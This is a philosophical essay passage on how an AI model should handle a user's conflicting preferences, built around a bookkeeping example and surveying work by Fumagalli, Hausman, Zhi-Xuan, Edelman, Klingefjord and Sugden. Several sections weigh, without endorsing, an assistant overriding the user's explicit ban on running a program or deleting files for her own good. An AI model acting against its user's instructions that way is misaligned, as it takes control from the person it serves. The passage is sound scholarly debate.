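Critics also say that the conditions allow several conflicting reconstructions of what someone prefers. Fumagalli answers that an observer can often narrow them to a range. Suppose the assistant can establish only that Mara's process preference against the program is between 50 and 120. At the true error rate of 2%, her average loss from errors is 8.

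| Value of finished accounts | Value of running the program | What the range supports |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Between −78 and −8 | Leave it off |
| 100 | Between −28 and 42 | Neither |
| 200 | Between 72 and 142 | Run it |

A range therefore settles the cases where a lot or very little is at stake, but not Mara's actual case, where the accounts are worth 100.

Fumagalli grants that reconstructing informed preferences usually requires normative assumptions about welfare. He says this is because the notion of welfare is partly evaluative on any theory. This answer works well for a theory of what is good for people, but less well for a principle on which only Mara's preferences may count. Even under that principle, the requirement of accurate information is easy to defend as Mara's own, because she wants the accounts to be correct, not just to believe they are.

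### Letting her meta-preferences select

If Mara has a view about which of her preferences should take priority, the assistant can follow it without bringing in values of its own. But a meta-preference doesn't take priority just because it is about other preferences, as the example of the crime-series fan's vague feeling about opera showed. The argument that disregarding a preference is still preference satisfaction works best when the meta-preference is strong, considered and unopposed, as when a smoker has told everyone for years that he wants to quit. It fails when Mara has no such view, and when she endorses her Sunday view on Sunday and her deadline view at the deadline.

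### Treating the selection as measurement

Ignoring misleading evidence of a preference isn't disregarding the preference, just as ignoring a thermometer next to an oven isn't disregarding the temperature of the room. If Mara is half asleep and types "run it" instead of "ruin it" in a message about the soup, an assistant that ignores the typed words isn't disregarding a preference. Armstrong's synthesis of partial preferences is an elaborate version of this defence that uses weights instead of a yes or no.

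The defence works only if Mara has an all-things-considered ranking of deadline and method to measure, just as a room has a temperature whatever the thermometer reads. She may have no such ranking, in which case an agent that chooses one for her is not measuring anything.

A designer could also call almost any filter a measurement of preferences, and claim that Tom the baker doesn't "really" want his rival Ines to fail. One test of whether a rule measures preferences is whether evidence about the person could make the agent give it up. If Mara writes back that she did mean the program, an assistant that was measuring her preference corrects itself. If Tom insists that he is calm, well informed and still wants Ines ruined, an assistant that filters malice doesn't change its answer. The assistant may be right not to help him, but its reason doesn't come from his preferences.

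### Preferences as evidence of welfare

Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, reject the claim that welfare consists in satisfying preferences, because false beliefs can lead people to prefer what is worse for them and people often care about things other than their own interests. Hausman and McPherson hold instead that preferences are good evidence of welfare when people are looking after their own interests and judge them reasonably well.

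Hersch, in *Can an evidential account justify relying on preferences for well-being policy?*, sets out three conditions in Hausman's version of the evidential account. The person must have true beliefs about her options, judge competently what is good for her, and aim at her own good. A mildly hungry woman who gives her sandwich to a starving stranger fails only the last condition, so her choice doesn't show that going hungry is good for her.

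To check these conditions, an economist needs some idea of what is good for people. Hausman relies on platitudes, such as that enjoyment makes a life better and illness makes it worse, which people accept whatever their theory of welfare. But if the platitudes already contain the answer, why look at choices at all? Hersch suggests a charitable reading, in which economists use platitudes to identify the kinds of situation where people choose well, and then trust people's choices in similar situations that no platitude covers.

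Hersch objects that the same platitudes support rival measures, such as surveys of life satisfaction. When the measures disagree, Hausman's account gives no reason to rely on preferences. *Hausman and McPherson on Welfare Economics and Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2015) makes the related point that someone still has to show that self-interested preferences are reliable enough, or at least the best evidence available.

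This approach removes the contradiction for an agent. Mara's two wishes become conflicting evidence about her welfare, and the agent need not accept both. But the agent now aims at her welfare, so it would have to set her wishes aside if something else predicted her welfare better. The condition that a wish must aim at one's own good also excludes some wishes that Mara would want her assistant to respect. Suppose she bans the program because her brother lost his bookkeeping job to it. Her ban is then no evidence about her own welfare, so on this approach the assistant has no reason to obey it.

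The table sets the four defences against four versions of Mara's conflict.

| Mara's conflict | Informed preferences | Her meta-preferences | Measurement | Evidence of welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her ban rests only on the false error rate | Settled | Settled if she wants the assistant to go by the facts | Settled | Settled |
| She knows the facts and firmly ranks method above deadline | Settled | Settled | Settled | Settled only if her ranking aims at her own good |
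| Her calm and deadline choices each claim priority | Open, unless one rests on a mistake | Circular | Open, unless one was a slip | May be settled |
| She knows the facts and hasn't decided | Open | Open | Nothing to measure | May be settled |

An agent can settle the last two conflicts only by replacing the principle and considering what is good for Mara. If it keeps the principle, it has to leave them unresolved, which is tolerable as long as it can message her and get an answer.

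### Standards for the assistant's role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) would give the agent a different target. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, they argue that preferences aren't basic, because people construct them from values and reasons. In their model, a person judges each option by several values, weighs those values as far as she can, and then chooses. The weighing sometimes fails to rank the options, and one of their examples is a choice between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. An agent that gives each option a single score would hide such gaps in a person's ranking.

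Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a single score does little harm in narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people usually know how to trade quality against cost. For a general assistant that serves someone over years, they would make the target the standards that suit its role rather than the person's preferences. They call these standards the normative ideal of a good assistant. They argue that developers already do something like this. When people rate a chatbot's answers for helpfulness or truthfulness, they apply a standard rather than report what they themselves would enjoy.

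On their account, a good assistant doesn't assume it knows for certain what someone wants. When a person's options are hard to compare, it helps them make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It respects the values behind their requests and lets those values change, but doesn't manipulate them, and it takes other people into account. Mara's assistant would therefore give her the facts and leave the decision to her. Her preferences still matter, since the assistant has to learn them to help her well, but it no longer needs to turn them into one ranking first.

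This standard gives less guidance if Mara falls asleep before deciding. Respect for her autonomy counts against both running the program over her objection and letting the deadline she cares about pass. A more detailed standard could include a rule for such nights, but someone would have to write it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to have a definitive list of standards and want everyone affected to negotiate them, so other people would help decide how Mara's assistant handles a conflict that is entirely hers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that clients don't write their accountants' professional rules either, but that is reassuring only if clients can go elsewhere.

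A defender of preferences could also reply that the ideal of a good assistant may appeal to us mainly because we would prefer such an assistant on reflection, in which case the standard rests on informed preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could answer that we would prefer it for reasons, and that those reasons support the standard directly. The two sides would then justify mostly the same behaviour from the assistant in different ways.

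### Richer models of value

Edelman and colleagues want agents to represent why a person ranks things as she does. If someone puts her career before her relationships, her preference ordering is the same whether she is ambitious or giving in to pressure. They are equally critical of values written as plain text. A chatbot told to "be helpful" might give a student the answers to a take-home exam, refuse, or explain the ideas without the answers, and could defend any of these as helpful.

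Their alternative, "thick models of value", constrains the form of a value but not its content, much as a grammar constrains how sentences are built but not what people say with them. They describe four kinds of constraint. A model can admit only what a person considers part of living well, which excludes mere means such as wealth. It can require that a value or norm be connected to situations people have faced or practices they share. It can include a test of whether a value remains beneficial across different people and circumstances. Or it can require that a new value improve on an old one, for instance by correcting an omission. If honesty and tact conflict, respect for the listener may be a more comprehensive value that explains when each should come first.

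An assistant built this way might find that Mara's ban expresses a wish to know where her money goes. She might then accept the program if it explained every entry, and object to a human accountant who explained nothing. A ranking of options wouldn't contain this useful information. But perhaps she just finds the program unpleasant. Edelman and colleagues want to separate values from tastes and fads, so her dislike may not count as a value. The assistant still has to decide what to do about her dislike, and most of what people ask of assistants is a matter of taste.

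These models openly bring in an outside standard. Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences applies here too, because if every account of welfare needs normative assumptions, needing some doesn't count against preferences in particular. It is more useful to compare the assumptions themselves. "She should know the true error rate" is much less controversial than a theory of which concerns are part of living well. Edelman and colleagues describe their approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

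### The moral graph

One of the implementations is an earlier method for building a "moral graph". *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) reports a trial of it with 500 people representative of the United States in age, sex and political affiliation. The method combines many people's values, but its way of relating one value to another could also apply within one person.

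Each participant picked one of three questions a user might ask a chatbot. The questions came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January used. GPT-4 then interviewed the participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer. If the participant offered a slogan, GPT-4 asked about their own past choices and what they had attended to in making them. It summarised the result on a "values card", a short list of things to attend to, which the participant could edit.

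GPT-4 also wrote stories about a person who moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant read three and said whether the person had become wiser. Klingefjord and colleagues call a value wiser in a given context if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the old one there, because the new value clarifies what mattered in the old one or balances it with other concerns. When a majority agreed that the person had become wiser, the researchers added an arrow to the graph from the old value to the new one. They then found the leading values in each context with PageRank, an algorithm that gives a value more credit for an arrow from a highly ranked value.

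The process took a median of 15 minutes; 97% of participants arrived at a card, and 89.1% felt well represented. The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. Klingefjord and colleagues also showed people their own value between one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% thought its position was fair. On abortion, women who had considered having one most often expressed the value "Informed Autonomy". It rose in the PageRank order as more votes came in, but slipped slightly in a simple count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence that the method brings out relevant experience without anyone naming the experts in advance.

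These figures show that people liked the process, but a process can feel fair and still mislead people. The votes on wisdom are the weakest evidence, because GPT-4 wrote the stories to make each change look like a gain. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how far a convincing story can sway people. Showing some participants the same change in reverse would be a simple check. The study also covered only one country and did not establish whether people prefer a model trained on such a graph.

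Suppose Mara has one card about recognising every entry in her books and another about meeting her obligations without a scramble. If she agrees that a third value, settling money matters early enough to check them, is wiser than both, she can start earlier next year and avoid the conflict, but this doesn't help her with the conflict she faces at eleven tonight.

A graph can also contain cycles. Klingefjord and colleagues found a small one in their study and ignored its arrows when they combined the results. They say their method can't resolve cycles, and suggest using separate models for different people or another method such as voting. Neither suggestion helps someone whose own values form a cycle, so moving from preferences to values won't necessarily solve the problem of selection.

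### Securing opportunities and leaving coherence aside

Sugden does not select among a person's preferences. He thinks that reconstructing someone's true preferences is "a mirage" (quoted by Fumagalli). His opportunity criterion ranks sets of options rather than the options themselves. A set that contains everything in another set and something more gives a person more opportunity, whatever she would choose from it and even if her choices are inconsistent. He treats her as responsible for her choices, including the ones she later reverses.

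An assistant that followed this criterion would try to keep all of Mara's options open. It could draft the request for an extension, find out how late the accountant takes jobs, and have the program ready without starting it. It wouldn't need to know which of her preferences is the real one, because she could still choose according to whichever she has at the time.

The criterion can't compare two sets when neither contains the other. Reserving the accountant's last free hour might cost a deposit that Mara could have spent on something else, and the criterion doesn't rank the hour against the money. It also suits shops and markets, where people choose for themselves, better than an agent that must act for someone else. At one minute to midnight, with Mara asleep, the agent closes off an option whether it runs the program or waits.

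Some people also want fewer options, such as a smoker who asks his assistant on Monday to refuse him cigarettes on Tuesday. A supporter of Sugden could say that the chance to bind oneself is an opportunity too, but providing it on Monday takes away an opportunity on Tuesday.

Fumagalli replies to Sugden that people's choices are rarely too inconsistent to reconstruct any preferences from them. An observer can often work from the consistent part of someone's choices. This seems right for Mara's choice between the accountant and filing late, where she never wavers, but Sugden's approach is more useful where she does.

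### Final aims and the right to choose badly

An agent that sets a person's wishes aside for her own good can be accused of paternalism. *Maximizing respect for others' self-regarding preferences*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, divides the rejection of paternalism into two parts. The first is deferring to what people ultimately want rather than to one's own theory of what is good for them, and the second is respecting their right to make imprudent choices, such as putting a weak present preference before a strong future one.

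Suppose Mara accepts the 2% figure and no longer minds the program, but she is watching a film and tells the assistant to leave the accounts alone. Just knowing that it was working on them would spoil the film, and she would mind that at a strength of 10. Tomorrow she will mind the missing accounts at 92, and she admits that tomorrow matters as much as tonight. Running the program therefore serves her own aims better, by a margin of 82. An agent that defers to her final aims would run it, while an agent that defers to her right to choose would remind her of the fine once and let her watch the film.

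| Situation | Deferring to her final aims | Deferring to her right to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant thinks she would be happier if she cared less about her books | Serve the aims she has | Serve the aims she has |
| She bans the program over a false error rate and is awake | Correct her and, if her aims favour it, run the program even if she still refuses | Correct her and accept her answer |
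| She bans it for the same reason and can't be reached | Run it | Leave it off |
| She knows the facts and puts the film first | Run it | Leave it off |
| In a temper, she orders it to delete the only copy of her books | Keep a copy | Warn her, ask again, then delete |

The two kinds of deference agree only in the first row, where the assistant would be replacing Mara's idea of a good life with its own. An agent can therefore avoid that kind of paternalism and still overrule her every evening. The defence of informed preferences can be misused in the same way. Even if Fumagalli is right about what makes Mara better off, it doesn't follow that her assistant may bring it about against her will.

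The case for overruling her is strongest in the last row, where the loss is permanent and she will probably regret it within the hour. An agent that always obeyed her would let one bad evening ruin her year. But an agent that acts on her final aims relies on its own estimate of them, and a ban guards against errors in that estimate. The estimate might leave out how rarely she gets an evening to herself. She also couldn't give the agent an instruction it was bound to obey, because it would treat each refusal as possibly another of her mistakes.

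Counting Mara's wish to decide for herself as a further preference doesn't protect her much. If deciding is worth 5 to her, a gain of 82 still outweighs it. The essay treats autonomy as something to maximise, and supports strict rights only because of their good effects. By that reasoning, an assistant might overrule Mara tonight to save the shop and, with it, many of her later choices. A designer who wants the agent to respect her refusal however large the gain has to make that refusal a limit on what the agent may do. The limit is also a standard from outside her preferences, but it doesn't commit the agent to a view about which of them should take priority.

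Even this limit doesn't settle the smoker's case, because he exercises his right to choose on both Monday and Tuesday. The assistant can at least ask him on Monday how he can later cancel the instruction, perhaps with a day's notice.

Respecting a bad choice doesn't always require helping with it. A friend can decline to drive someone to the casino without taking her car keys. An assistant could refuse to buy cigarettes but leave the smoker free to walk to the shop. The difference between declining to help and preventing the choice matters less for someone who does her banking, shopping and filing through one assistant, because she may have no practical way to act on her choice if it declines.
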